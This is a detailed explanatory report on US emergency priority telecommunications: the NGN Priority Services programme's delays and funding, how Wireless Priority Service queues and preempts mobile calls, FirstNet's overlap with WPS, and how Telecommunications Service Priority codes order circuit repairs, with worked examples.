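The National Communications System started preparing for the move to internet-based networks fairly early. In fiscal 2006 it took part in an experimental testbed for priority on the new networks, according to its *Fiscal Year 2006 Report*. By December 2007 the agency and international standards bodies had completed the first engineering standards for priority on internet-based voice calls.

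Its planning was less advanced. When GAO reviewed the project in 2009, the agency running it could not give a total cost or a timetable, or explain how it would handle the known technical problems. It had not decided how to authenticate users or which version of the internet protocol to use. Frequent changes of management probably made planning harder. Since January 2007 the agency had had two directors and an acting director, and three people had held the job of overseeing the project day to day.

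Congress had already begun to hold back money. For fiscal 2008 it provided $21 million, about 60 percent less than requested, after the appropriations committees found that the agency had not justified the increase. For fiscal 2009 it withheld half the funding until the agency produced a spending plan. The agency had meant to submit the plan in January 2009 but was still reviewing it internally in May.

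In 2008 the agency decided to work on voice first and data much later. The present programme, Next Generation Network Priority Services, received formal approval in 2010 and follows the same order, with voice as Phase 1 and data and video as Phase 2. It pays three major telephone companies to develop the features on their own public networks. Once the features are working, CISA's existing priority service maintains them.

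Phase 1 had three parts, which the programme calls increments:

| Increment | Part of the network | Cost and schedule goals set | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core networks | January 2011 | October 2018 |
| 2 | Mobile networks | November 2013 | December 2022 |
| 3 | Landline connections | April 2018 | October 2025, as declared by the programme |

These dates are later than officials once expected. In 2009 they expected AT&T to support priority on internet-based voice calls by 2010, and Sprint and Verizon by 2014. The first core service began in 2013. The mobile part was due to be fully deployed in 2020, according to the advisory council's 2017 report, but deployment took until the end of 2022. The National Communications System also predicted in 2009 that telephone companies would finish moving away from circuit switching by 2025. The programme declared the last voice features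 ready that year, which left no margin if the prediction was right.

GAO reported that Phase 1 had met all six of its main performance requirements and was within its current cost limits. But as of January 2026, CISA was still reviewing the declaration of full operation, and DHS had not made its final decision on the phase. Officials blamed the delay on a lapse in government funding and the closure of the DHS office that oversaw major purchases. GAO found that DHS dissolved that office in October 2025 and had restored at least part of it by May 2026.

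The programme also lost coverage in this period, when 16 regional telephone companies dropped out because it did not extend a contract for integration services. CISA officials told GAO that priority services would no longer be available in rural areas, including in Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Alaska. That may overstate the loss, since the nationwide companies also serve parts of those places and still have contracts. The officials were trying to arrange a replacement for the lapsed contract.

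Security was the other weakness. DHS's testing office judged the final increment effective but "not cyber resilient", because the priority features run on company networks that are vulnerable to attack. CISA said it struggled to learn how the companies protect those networks, since they keep the details confidential. It has added contract terms that require the three major companies to hold a cyber exercise and to attest that they use specified security protocols. The attestations are useful, but CISA still relies on the companies' own statements for much of what they do.

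### Priority for data

CISA's programme does not yet give priority to data such as email, video and web access, though companies may choose to do so. Phase 2 was supposed to add data priority. GAO reported in 2026 that testing of the phase's seven performance requirements had not begun and that CISA might revise them.

Data is harder to prioritise than voice, partly because it has many uses. Somebody has to decide whether a fire chief's text messages, video and web browsing should all have the same priority, and whether a sensor at a power station should have priority at all. The advisory council suggested a role might carry high priority for voice and text messages but not for internet access. It also thought priorities might need to change during an emergency, for example to help a person trapped in the affected area.

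Telephone companies also control only part of the path. They can deliver a request to a website faster, but they cannot make the website's computers answer sooner. The council therefore recommended that policymakers and suppliers work with application, social media and content companies on priority access to critical information.

Funding constraints have been the more immediate obstacle, leading programme officials to stop all Phase 2 trial work in September 2024. They have also postponed approval of Phase 2's first full cost and schedule goals from December 2024 to December 2026. They now expect $18 million a year in funding over the next five years, down from $25 million.

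Their new plan begins with 5G, the current generation of mobile technology. By 2030, it would provide priority with three major companies for 5G voice calls and for the signalling that sets up 5G connections. Officials regard the signalling as the foundation for any later data service. They have deferred the rest of Phase 2 until they get more money.

CISA later added voice calls over 5G to Phase 2, partly because users ranked them among their most important needs in a survey, and partly to fit the companies' development schedules. That is a reasonable use of a small budget, but it delays priority for email, video and web access until after 2030 unless funding improves.

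The programme has also lost five of its 13 federal staff, and CISA ended or did not extend eight supporting contracts. Officials have borrowed staff from elsewhere in the agency but told GAO they could not keep doing so in the long term.

The whole programme had $28.6 million in procurement funding for fiscal 2025, according to OpenOMB's *Procurement, Construction, and Improvements, NPPD*. The White House budget office approved more money for fiscal 2026 (OMB, 2026). For fiscal 2027, DHS has asked Congress for $420.5 million for CISA's entire procurement account, a cut of 14 percent, but its budget overview gives no separate figure for priority services.

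## Priority on mobile networks

In a disaster, the radio channels near the scene are usually the most crowded part of a mobile network. WPS moves its users to the front of the line for those channels, and some mobile companies now let certain WPS calls displace other people's calls.

### How a WPS call gets through

Suppose an emergency manager in a flooded town needs to call a hospital, and every channel at the nearest base station is in use. The manager dials *272 and then the hospital's number. The phone sends a short request for a channel over a control channel shared with nearby phones. If the request arrives, the network recognises the code and gives the call priority.

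An ordinary call would fail at this point because no radio channel is free, but the manager's call joins a queue. The network orders the queue by WPS level, with level 1 at the front, and then by when each call arrived. A mayor at level 1 who dials 20 seconds after a paramedic at level 3 goes ahead of the paramedic.

The queue is short. Zhou and Beard, two engineers who modelled emergency calls on mobile networks, gave it five places because adding more soon makes little difference. Under the scheme in *Method and system for wireless priority call processing* (Sliva, 2009), a patent assigned to the equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent, a new caller who reaches a full queue and outranks someone in it replaces the lowest-ranked person waiting. If several share the lowest rank, the latest to arrive is replaced. If the new caller outranks nobody, the new call fails.

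If the manager doesn't get a channel within about half a minute, the network drops the call and the manager has to dial again. Zhou and Beard assumed an average limit of 28 seconds, a figure from a 2002 study by the firm Nyquetek, which had treated the limit as fixed. That is close to the government's original target of a 95 percent chance of getting a channel within about 30 seconds, as given in NSTAC's *Wireless Task Force Report* (2002).

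Once the manager gets a channel, the call goes from the base station to the mobile company's switching centre, then to the hospital's landline network. The mobile company passes the manager's priority level to the other networks on the route. According to AT&T's 2020 description of WPS, the call may have to queue again for a trunk (a line between two switches).

If the manager is calling another mobile phone, that phone needs a radio channel too. If none is free, the network at the far end puts the call in a second queue with the same order of priority. A call between two crowded areas can therefore wait at both ends.

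### Why users combine WPS with GETS

The first version of WPS gave priority only on the caller's radio link. The call then competed with ordinary traffic for trunks and for any radio channel it needed at the receiving end. Users could avoid some of that competition by dialling *272 and then the GETS access number.

The government planned to follow this with an end-to-end version, due in late 2003, that would work with GETS and carry priority to any mobile or landline phone. NSTAC found in 2002 that some mobile companies did not yet have the trunks to connect with the long-distance companies that handle GETS calls.

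CISA still recommends using GETS and WPS together to improve the chance of completing a call, and its PTS Dialer app starts both for people who subscribe to both. Now that WPS carries priority beyond the first radio link, the main remaining benefit of adding GETS is probably its choice of three long-distance companies.

### How the network keeps channels for the public

A mobile company could give officials priority by reserving channels for them. *Channel Reservation vs. PACA Queuing* (Young, 1999) compared this method with queueing in a simulation for the National Communications System. One call arrived every second for 10,000 seconds. When 1 percent of calls had priority and calls lasted 150 seconds on average, queueing completed all the priority calls. Reserving a fixed set of channels completed 83 percent of them, and keeping one channel at a time free for the next priority caller completed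 94 percent. Fixed reservation could also leave channels idle while ordinary callers could not get through.

Queueing did better because it let officials use any channel, but that could leave few channels for the public. When a quarter of the calls in the simulation had priority, those calls took 96 percent of the channels.

WPS therefore needed a more exact limit than the FCC's "reasonable amount" of spectrum for the public. The government and the mobile companies agreed that the public would get at least 75 percent of channel capacity, according to Zhou and Beard. Engineers implemented this with a counting rule. While priority callers are waiting, they get one in every four channels that become free, and the public gets the other three.

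Sliva's patent describes how a network can apply such a rule. In this design, ordinary callers do not queue, so when their turn comes, the network briefly holds the free channel for the next ordinary caller who tries. If nobody tries before a timer runs out, a waiting priority caller gets the channel, and the network does not count that call towards either group's share. The rule applies only while priority callers are waiting.

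The patent also describes a flaw in the industry's 2004 requirements for one type of network. The requirements provided a single queue for each sector (the part of a cell that one set of antennas serves), even if the sector used two radio bands. One official with an older phone could start a queue for the crowded band, and the network would then also restrict new calls on the other band, which had free channels. Sliva proposed a separate queue for each band.

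The public can get less than three-quarters of the capacity even when it is given three of every four free channels. Zhou and Beard tested a version of the rule in which ordinary callers also queue. In one case, priority demand was 160 percent of what the cell could carry, and new calls from the public alone would have filled the cell. The public got 58 percent of the channels. Ordinary callers in the model gave up after about 5 seconds, much sooner than officials, so there were often too few of them waiting to use the public's turns.

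That was an extreme case, which would take 2,880 priority calls an hour in a cell with 50 channels and 100-second calls. When priority demand was lower and public demand was very heavy, officials instead got less than their quarter. Zhou and Beard proposed replacing the fixed count with odds that changed with demand, which kept the shares closer to the target in their model.

### An illustrative example

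The calculations below are for an imaginary cell with 50 channels and an average call length of 100 seconds, the same values Zhou and Beard used.

Engineers measure telephone demand in erlangs. One erlang is enough demand to keep one channel busy all the time. Demand in erlangs is the number of call attempts per second multiplied by the average length of a call in seconds. If people attempt 0.4 calls a second and each lasts 100 seconds, demand is 40 erlangs.

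The Erlang B formula gives the share of calls that fail because every channel is busy. With N channels and A erlangs of demand, that share is:

B = (A^N / N!) ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … + A^N / N!)

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and that blocked callers neither wait nor redial.

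About 2 percent of calls fail at 40 erlangs of demand, and about 88 percent fail at 400. Real congestion can be worse, partly because people redial. RCR Wireless News reported in 2001 that Richard Clarke, then President Bush's adviser on cyber security, had warned that the share of calls completed could fall well below 5 percent.

When all 50 channels are busy with calls of 100 seconds, one comes free every 2 seconds on average. Priority callers get one in four, so they get a channel every 8 seconds, or 450 an hour. The time they wait depends on how close they come to that limit:

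| Priority calls per hour | Average wait | Result |
|---:|---:|---|
| 225 | 8 seconds | About 1 percent wait more than 30 seconds |
| 360 | 20 seconds | About a fifth wait more than 30 seconds |
| 600 | No stable average | At least a quarter of priority calls fail |

The first two rows assume that priority calls arrive at random, that their turns come at even intervals, and that callers wait as long as necessary. At 360 calls an hour, the cell would miss the government's original target even though priority demand would be below the limit. Above 450 calls an hour, people join the queue faster than they leave it, and it overflows. Lower-ranked users then lose most, because higher-ranked callers can take their places.

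In this example, priority calls modestly reduce the public's chance of getting through. At 400 erlangs, people attempt 14,400 calls an hour and the cell can carry about 1,800, so without priority each call has about a 12.5 percent chance of success. If 450 priority calls get through, the chance for everyone else falls to just under 10 percent. Some mobile companies told NSTAC that even a small increase in failed calls might send customers to competitors that did not offer WPS. NSTAC thought the solution was for all companies to offer it.

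The limit at a single site can be low. NSTAC cited a study of medium-sized markets such as Baton Rouge, Louisiana, where an average cell site had 54 to 108 channels. With a quarter of that capacity reserved, a site could support 45 to 100 NS/EP users. NSTAC noted that first responders in most major disasters work within range of only a few cell sites.

### When the phone cannot reach the queue

A WPS caller can join the queue only if the phone's first request reaches the network. That request travels over the shared control channel, which can become overloaded when thousands of people try to call at once. If the request is blocked, the network cannot identify the call as an official's, so the official's priority level has no effect.

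A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose phones send requests in short time slots, and if two requests share a slot, both fail. If each slot has an average of one other request, a phone's chance of getting through is about 37 percent. With an average of five, it is less than 1 percent. Real networks can handle more traffic than this because they can separate many simultaneous requests and tell phones to spread out their retries, but they still have a limit.

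The remedy is priority signalling, which gives the official's request an advantage before the network assigns a voice channel. When NTIA asked the FCC to authorise it explicitly, it said that the Los Angeles earthquake of July 2008, the Virginia earthquake of 2011 and the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 had "reinforced the need" for it. All three events were sudden, so many people would have tried to use their phones within the same few minutes. The FCC repeated NTIA's statement in its 2022 order but did not say how many WPS requests had failed to reach the network during any of these events.

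Mobile companies had already begun to introduce priority signalling. By 2018, DHS had arranged for it on 3G networks and was adding a more advanced version for 4G voice calls. The FCC found that its rules had never prohibited priority signalling, and explicitly authorised it to make this clear. CISA (2023) published a comment crediting the "highest signaling priority" with making WPS a "game-changing service" for its users.

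### Priority on 4G and 5G networks

On 4G and 5G networks, voice calls travel as packets and share the cell's radio capacity with messages and video. These networks have separate controls for which phones may request a connection and which connections get capacity.

Mobile networks use access classes to control when phones can request a connection. Under the standards of 3GPP, the international body for mobile technology, each ordinary subscriber's SIM card belongs to one of ten classes, numbered 0 to 9. Classes 11 to 15 are for special users such as emergency services, security services and utilities. An overloaded 4G cell can broadcast a restriction on the ordinary classes. Each ordinary phone then uses a random number to determine whether it can send a request now or must wait, while phones in an exempt special class can send theirs immediately. This leaves more of the control channel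 free for people with priority. On 5G, phones use access identities for much the same purpose, and one identity is for subscribers to government priority services.

Allocation and retention priority controls who gets capacity after a request arrives. The network gives each connection a rank from 1, the highest, to 15. It also records whether the connection may take capacity from one with a lower rank, and whether a connection with a higher rank may take capacity from it. A company can therefore give WPS users a high rank without allowing them to cut anyone off. A separate setting controls how quickly the network sends a connection's packets once it has capacity.

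The one-in-four rule is harder to apply to these networks, because a finished call may have no single voice channel to release. Zhou and Beard argued that their methods would still work if engineers converted the load on a newer network into an equivalent number of calls. They also noted that data transfers, unlike voice calls, can often slow down to fit the remaining capacity. Verizon's *Wireless Priority Service* and T-Mobile's *Priority Access & Preemption*, which describe the service to customers, do not specify what share the public keeps.

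Users of the newer networks may not always have to dial *272. In 2022 the FCC stopped requiring them to request priority on each call, after NTIA argued that the rule slowed emergency response. AT&T had wanted to keep the rule so that calls would work properly across several companies' networks. The FCC left compatibility between networks to DHS.

In May 2002, VoiceStream, the company that became T-Mobile, began automatically giving priority to every call from a WPS phone in Washington and New York, under a temporary waiver from the FCC. T-Mobile now gives its WPS customers priority automatically on its own network, but they need *272 or the dialling app to get priority on another company's network. Verizon's *Voice Priority* states that WPS always gives priority access to the company's 4G radio network, but Verizon also tells customers to dial *272 during congestion. Dialling the code is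 therefore safer than relying on automatic priority.

### Whether a WPS call can cut off another call

CISA's web page states that WPS calls "do not preempt calls in progress", and CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) repeats this. However, Verizon and T-Mobile both advertise preemption for WPS users.

The disagreement goes back to the FCC's original rules, which described WPS as a service that "does not preempt calls in progress". NTIA read this as a prohibition, while AT&T and Verizon thought it only described the service and left companies free to offer more. NTIA asked the FCC to allow preemption for voice calls from users at levels 1 and 2, who numbered fewer than 20,000 in a country with almost 396 million mobile connections. In its 2020 proposal, the FCC agreed with the companies that the old rules did not forbid preemption, but proposed explicitly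 allowing it for those two levels for clarity.

AT&T objected that naming only two of the five levels might suggest that preemption was illegal for the other three. The final rules of 2022 therefore allow users at all five levels to preempt or degrade other communications in progress, except 911 emergency calls. The rules cover data, text and video as well as voice. The change meant that companies could offer preemption to more than 606,000 subscribers instead of fewer than 20,000. The permission was still in the rules in August 2026, when CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, last checked them.

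Verizon offers preemption on 4G voice calls to eligible government customers who complete a qualification process. Its other WPS users wait in a queue for the next available voice channel. T-Mobile offers preemption for voice calls on WPS lines but only priority for data, and its customers do not get preemption on other companies' networks. AT&T's 2020 description of WPS listed priority and trunk queueing but not preemption. That description predates the new rules, so AT&T may have changed the service since.

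The companies run the networks and set out specific conditions for preemption, so their accounts are better evidence of current practice than CISA's general statement. Some WPS calls can now preempt other calls, depending on the company, the customer's line and the network carrying the call. CISA's wording closely matches the FCC's old rule and may be out of date. An official who relied on it might underestimate what the service can do, and a member of the public might wrongly assume a WPS call could never interrupt theirs.

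In Zhou and Beard's model, officials could take channels from ordinary callers until priority calls occupied a set share of the cell, and interrupted calls went into a queue to resume. Officials who got a channel got it without waiting, and the scheme did better than queueing on almost every measure. But at most levels of demand, about 10 percent of ordinary callers who had started a call in the cell lost it.

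Degradation could be less disruptive on newer networks. A voice call needs much less capacity than video, so a company may often be able to make room for one by slowing other people's data. In 2020 the FCC asked whether degradation would be enough without preemption. Its final rules permit both, and the companies have not published how often they use either for WPS.

### FirstNet and WPS

FirstNet, the national network for first responders, gives its users a mobile service with priority built in, whereas WPS adds priority to calls on ordinary mobile plans. FirstNet also has its own band of radio spectrum, Band 14. Ordinary AT&T customers can use the band when there is room, but the network removes them during congestion, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Challenges Due to Shared NPSBN Network Architecture* (2026).

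AT&T won a 25-year contract in 2017 to build FirstNet on its commercial network, and it owns and runs the service. A federal body, the FirstNet Authority, oversees the contract. In late 2017, AT&T introduced preemption for FirstNet users, which lets them displace most ordinary users. RCR Wireless News' *NTIA asks FCC to update Wireless Priority Service* described preemption as one of the features that public safety agencies had wanted most. NTIA requested preemption on WPS in 2018.

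An official can have FirstNet and WPS on the same phone. FirstNet gives priority to both data and voice on its own network. WPS helps when a call has to reach a colleague on another company's crowded network, because the call can keep its priority there. CISA lists FirstNet and several regional networks among those that carry WPS. It warns that priority may be partial when a phone roams on a partner's network, as T-Mobile customers' phones do in Alaska and Verizon customers' phones do in Puerto Rico.

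The FCC's rules don't make clear who comes first when WPS and FirstNet users compete for the same capacity. The rules put WPS level 1 above every other priority service that a participating company offers, but they also let FirstNet rank its own users. For example, the FCC did not say how AT&T should choose between a governor at level 1 of WPS and a firefighter using FirstNet if both need capacity on its equipment.

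Verizon sells competing priority and preemption services to public safety agencies, and T-Mobile's *Priority Access and Preemption for Critical Communications* (2026) promotes another competitor, T-Priority, to emergency workers and to people who restore essential services after disasters. The FCC based its FirstNet decision on that network's separate legal authority, so the decision does not automatically exempt these other services from the rule that puts WPS level 1 first.

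The 2012 law that created the FirstNet Authority ends it after 15 years, in February 2027, unless Congress renews it. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization*, reported in November that renewal had become part of a debate over who should control the network. The inspector general had raised a related concern in August, calling for independent oversight of the network's cybersecurity. The inspector general's staff had planned to test the network's security themselves but could not reach an agreement with AT&T to do so or to review tests by other firms.

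## Priority for repairing and installing circuits

Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) gives telephone companies a ranking to follow when they decide where to send repair crews first. Repairing a damaged circuit can take a crew hours or days, whereas software on a mobile network can prioritize calls within seconds.

### The code attached to each circuit

A TSP assignment is a 12-character code for one circuit. CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Service Vendor Guide* (2025) uses the example TSP0A2M6C-03. The first nine characters identify the assignment, and the last two give its priority levels for installation and repair, in that order. This circuit therefore has no installation priority and a repair priority of 3. A code that ends in 00 cancels the priority.

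After the user passes on the code, the telephone company enters it in its installation and repair databases, according to *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP)*, CenturyLink's page for wholesale customers. If the circuit later fails, CenturyLink gives it priority without another request.

Users must request repair priority before an outage. If they could request it afterwards, every organisation with a dead line would have a reason to do so, just when the company was trying to plan its repairs. CISA tries to process requests for repair priority within 10 working days, though its limit is 30 days, and handles requests for installation priority immediately.

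A code can cover less than its user expects. Large circuits carry smaller ones. A DS1, for example, is a common type of business line with room for 24 voice channels. At CenturyLink, a code can cover the DS1 or an individual channel, but not both. The company may regard a DS1 as working even if some of its channels have failed, so an organisation that depends on one particular channel may need a code for that channel and another for the DS1.

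In 2009 GAO found that companies charged up to $100 per circuit to set up TSP, then up to $10 per circuit each month. At the maximum rates, an organisation with 50 circuits would pay $5,000 upfront and $6,000 a year.

Priority may also cover only part of a circuit's route. In its 2019 petition to the FCC, *Revision of Rules and Requirements For Telecommunications Service Priority*, NTIA described companies that could offer priority in only part of their service area. Some customers wrongly believed the whole circuit had priority. In other cases, the main company rented the final stretch to the customer's building from a firm that had no duty to offer TSP. NTIA wanted companies to tell customers which parts of a circuit had priority, but the FCC's final rules do not require this. TSP also does not cover equipment and wiring on the customer's premises, which the customer must arrange to have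 repaired.

Codes can disappear from a company's records as well. A user who changes telephone companies needs a new code. CenturyLink tells its wholesale customers to repeat the existing code whenever they change an order, so that it stays in the repair system. Once a year, CISA compares its list of codes with each company's to catch mistakes. The company must take its data from the records it uses for repairs, which makes the check more useful than one against a separate list. Companies must also check their subcontractors' records at least once every three years.

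### Levels and categories

The levels for installation, from highest to lowest, are E, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The levels for repair are 1 to 5. A circuit with any of these levels comes before a circuit with none.

Level E is for the Emergency category, which covers new circuits that a user needs as soon as possible, whatever the cost. A circuit can qualify if it supports the response to a disaster that the president has declared, for example, or helps protect Americans in danger. The Essential category covers new circuits that a user needs by a particular date and existing circuits that need prompt repair. It has four subcategories, and the FCC limits the levels that each can normally receive in peacetime or a crisis:

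| Essential subcategory | Examples of what the circuit supports | Levels for installation and repair |
|---|---|---|
| National security leadership | Presidential communications, command of the armed forces, warning of a catastrophic attack | 1 |
| National security posture and attack warning | Military mobilisation, diplomacy, continuity of the federal government | 2 to 5 |
| Public health, safety, and law and order | Police, hospitals, public utilities, air traffic control | 3 to 5 |
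| Public welfare and the economy | Food distribution, the financial system, control of environmental hazards | 4 or 5 |

TSP is much stricter than WPS about its top level. A mayor can have the same WPS level as the president, but a city's police circuits normally cannot rise above level 3 in TSP. The FCC reserves the leadership subcategory for circuits essential to national survival in a nuclear attack, and for control circuits that companies need for installing or repairing other priority circuits.

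DHS has described the top subcategory more loosely. The Office of Emergency Communications' *Telecommunications Service Priority Operations Guide* (2016) extended it to natural disasters and terrorist attacks, and allowed circuits in it to have any priority level from 1 to 5. The FCC's rules take precedence if the two conflict.

Within each subcategory, the level depends partly on how well the user looks after its own equipment. According to CISA, a user that provides more support, such as spare equipment, can request a higher level. This makes sense because repairing the line quickly helps little if the building's own telephone system is broken.

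The Office of Emergency Communications also told users to seek priority for only the minimum number of circuits they needed, and normally not for back-up circuits. The number of registered circuits still nearly doubled between fiscal 2008, when GAO reported about 191,000, and 2022. Users were not necessarily registering circuits they didn't need, because the number of organisations in the scheme had roughly doubled by 2015. But the growth meant that more circuits could compete for the same crews after a large disaster.

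### The order of repair

The company repairs circuits in order of level, starting with level 1. If several circuits have the same level, it starts with the one it can return to service first. A crew already working on a level 3 circuit should not normally leave it for another level 3 circuit.

The level also affects whether a crew goes out at night or on weekends. For levels 1, 2 and 3, the company must send one outside business hours if necessary. For levels 4 and 5, it must do so only if the next business day is more than 24 hours away. For example, a level 4 circuit that fails on a Tuesday night can wait until Wednesday morning, but one that fails on a Saturday morning cannot wait until Monday.

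The company must also reroute a priority circuit if that would restore it sooner. If the company and its customers cannot settle a dispute about the order of work, they refer it to DHS.

Repairs and installations can compete for the same staff. CISA tells companies to resolve such conflicts in this order:

1. Repair circuits with repair level 1.
2. Install new circuits with level E.
3. Repair circuits with repair levels 2 to 5.
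4. Install new circuits with levels 1 to 5.

A new emergency line therefore comes before the repair of most existing priority circuits. Companies install level E circuits in the order they receive the requests. For the other installation levels, they go by level and then by the date the user needs the circuit.

At least one company has described the order differently. Frontier's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP)* (2018), a guide for wholesale customers, states that Frontier will first handle "any trouble" on a circuit whose installation level is E. Under CISA's sequence, an E helps a user get a new circuit, but the repair level determines how soon that circuit is fixed if it later fails. If Frontier's staff followed their guide literally, they could repair a circuit with a low repair priority before one with repair level 1, the highest.

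The FCC lets companies restore circuits out of priority order when they share a cable or other equipment. Repairing a cable may restore everything on it at once, including circuits with a low priority or none, while higher-priority circuits elsewhere are still down. Without this exception, a company might have to leave repaired circuits switched off until the higher-priority ones were restored, which would help nobody. When several cables fail, CISA tells companies to consider the priority levels of the circuits on each. A cable that carries circuits at levels 1 and 2 should be repaired before one that carries levels 3, 4 and 5, but CISA leaves less obvious cases to the company's judgment.

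### Taking over another customer's circuit

If a company has no free circuit to restore a priority user's service, it may take one from another customer. This is a harsher form of preemption than cutting off a phone call, because the customer may lose the circuit for hours or days and can't redial.

The company must first look for a suitable spare circuit. If it has none, it may take one from a customer without TSP. It may also use circuits from the public telephone network, but only after making sure that enough remain for the public. The FCC lets the company use its best judgment to decide how many are enough.

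If those options fail, the company may take a circuit from another TSP user with a lower priority level. It starts with the lowest level, so a level 5 user loses a circuit before a level 4 user does. The company follows the same sequence when it needs a circuit for a level E installation, but it may choose its own sequence for installations at levels 1 to 5.

The customer who loses the circuit has no right to refuse. The company must make its best effort to tell that customer why it took the circuit and how long it expects to keep it.

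### Why the company's own control circuits come first

Telephone companies need working circuits of their own to repair their customers' circuits. Engineers send instructions to network equipment over control circuits, and technicians coordinate their work over lines called orderwires. If these fail, the company may be unable to reroute traffic or direct its crews properly.

The FCC therefore puts a company's own control circuits and orderwires ahead of all other circuits, including those at level 1. Nobody can preempt them, and the company does not need to apply for a TSP code.

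The exemption does not extend to control circuits that one company leases from another. CISA warns that the owner will not give a leased circuit priority unless it has a TSP code, so the company using it must apply for one like any other user. If the circuit is critical to restoring other priority services, it can qualify for level 1. In practice, the owner may not know that a leased circuit controls another company's network, as it would with its own control circuits.

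### An example with five failed circuits

Suppose a storm knocks out five circuits in a town, and the telephone company has one crew that can work around the clock. An attack-warning link at priority level 2 and a bank's payment link at level 5 share a damaged cable that would take six hours to repair. A 911 centre and a hospital have separate level 3 circuits, which would take two hours and four hours to repair, respectively. A shop's line has no priority and would take one hour.

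The crew starts with the cable because it carries the circuit with the highest level. The 911 centre comes next, since its circuit has the same level as the hospital's but takes less time to repair:

| Order of work | Circuit | Repair level | Back in service after |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Attack-warning link | 2 | 6 hours |
| 1 | Bank's payment link | 5 | 6 hours |
| 2 | 911 centre | 3 | 8 hours |
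| 3 | Hospital | 3 | 12 hours |
| 4 | Shop | None | 13 hours |

The bank gets its circuit back before the 911 centre and the hospital, despite its lower priority level, because it shares a cable with the warning link. The average outage is 9 hours. If the crew did the quickest jobs first, the average would fall to 7.4 hours, but the warning link would be out for 13 hours instead of 6.

Rerouting could change the repair order. If engineers could move the warning link to a spare circuit on an undamaged cable, it might be working again within minutes. If there were no spare, they could take an ordinary customer's circuit for it. The highest level left on the damaged cable would then be the bank's level 5, so the crew would repair the 911 and hospital circuits before that cable. 911 service would be back after 2 hours, the hospital's after 6, and the bank's after 12.

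The order of work would also change if a disaster team requested a level E line before the crew set out. The crew would install that line before making any of the five repairs, because none of the failed circuits has repair level 1.

### Emergency requests and time limits

A company that doubts whether a TSP code is genuine can check with CISA, but it must not delay an emergency installation while it does so. It may also accept a spoken request, and CISA expects a written order to follow within two working days. If the user cannot reach CISA or the FCC, the company may accept the request without a code.

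This could let someone obtain a circuit under false pretences, but otherwise a real disaster team would have to wait if a government office was closed or its telephones were down. That delay is a practical risk. CISA's guide states in one passage that companies can telephone at any hour to verify an emergency code, but another passage gives the hours as 4 p.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern time.

After a rush installation, the user must pay the authorised cost and report to the programme office within 90 days of receiving the circuit. The report identifies the emergency and states whether the installation met the user's need.

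Level E expires after 30 days unless the user obtains a 30-day extension. An emergency circuit can also have a repair level if it meets the Essential criteria. If it doesn't, it can have repair level 5 for 30 days, which can also be extended. These limits keep a temporary need from giving a circuit permanent priority.

Essential priority is harder to lose, because CISA does not cancel it as soon as its three-year term ends. If a user doesn't respond to the first renewal notice within 30 days, CISA sends a reminder. If there is still no response after another 10 business days, it writes to the head of the organisation. After 10 more business days, it may tell the telephone company to remove the priority. This protects a hospital that has missed a letter, but an unneeded priority can outlast its term by about two months.

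The confidentiality rules for TSP records are looser than NTIA wanted. Some companies had considered moving TSP administration overseas to save money, and NTIA asked for rules to eliminate the risk of foreign management of the data. The FCC instead required reasonable safeguards, after companies argued that firewalls and access controls mattered more than where the servers were.

### What "promptly" requires

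Until 2022 the FCC's rules set three different standards for how fast a company had to act. It had to install emergency circuits "as soon as possible", repair circuits "as quickly as practicable", and make its "best efforts" to install some other circuits on time. NTIA reported that the wording had confused users, companies and programme staff and led to unrealistic expectations among them.

NTIA asked the FCC to make companies "promptly allocate all resources necessary" for emergency installations and repairs. It also wanted companies to send crews regardless of overtime costs when a circuit had a high enough priority. If a safety or security restriction kept a crew from reaching the damage, the crew would have to set out as soon as the restriction ended.

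In *Comments of the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions* (2020), the industry's standards body objected that the meaning of "promptly" would depend on the emergency, and that companies might have to ignore costs and devote every available resource to TSP. The objection about costs is fairly weak, because users already have to pay authorised charges for priority work. The objection about resources is more serious, because a company with more damaged priority circuits than crews could not follow a rule that required "all resources necessary" for each circuit.

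The FCC adopted "promptly" but left out the demand for all necessary resources. It defined the word as "without delay" and explained that companies must act as quickly as is reasonable in the circumstances. It did not set a deadline in hours or a minimum number of staff. The FCC's *Appendix A to Part 64*, the current text of the rules, still had this standard in August 2026.

The FCC called the new standard a clear and enforceable floor. It is simpler than the old wording, but a hospital with a dead circuit still can't use it to work out when the repair is due. To show that a company had broken the rule, the hospital would need to know what other work the company had and which crews were available. CISA revised its guide almost three years after the FCC's decision, but the guide still uses all three of the old phrases.

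### The missing data on repair times

DHS asked for reports of repair times during disasters so it could judge whether TSP works when crews are scarce. In the 2019 petition, NTIA said that data from ordinary days could be useful but data from disasters was essential, because many circuits then need the same staff and equipment. The reporting requirement would have applied only in counties where the FCC had activated its voluntary system for reporting outages.

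Companies were concerned about the burden on staff and about voluntary reporting, and they also doubted that the comparison would mean much. ATIS pointed out that a TSP circuit might take longer to repair than an ordinary one because the damage was worse. Crews might be unable to reach it, as happened at checkpoints after Hurricane Katrina, or it might share a cable with ordinary circuits and be restored at the same time. The data could also be hard to collect, because some companies' systems could not link repairs to a particular disaster area and the equipment serving an area might be outside it.

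The FCC refused to require the reports. It recognised that the data could be valuable, but found that nobody had answered the companies' objections and that NTIA had not specified what companies would report or how often.

The data could still be useful despite these objections, if the reports were designed carefully. ATIS itself suggested that reporting wait until the disaster and the repairs were over, which would remove most of the burden on crews. Companies could also record the type of damage and when a crew first had access to it. DHS could then compare priority and ordinary circuits with similar damage, and treat those on shared cables separately. The limits of the companies' computer systems are harder to assess because ATIS did not provide cost estimates.

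Without such data, the public record does not show how much sooner a TSP circuit returns to service than an ordinary one, whether level 1 circuits return sooner than level 5 circuits, or how often companies depart from the required order. CISA's yearly check can confirm that a company's repair records contain the right code, but not that a dispatcher followed it.

The FCC asked DHS for an annual report on TSP, including the number of requests, the share of circuits at each level, and any serious misuse or other problems. It did not ask for repair times. DHS may learn something about installations from the reports that users must send within 90 days, but the rules don't require a similar report after a repair.

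## Performance after the attacks of 11 September 2001

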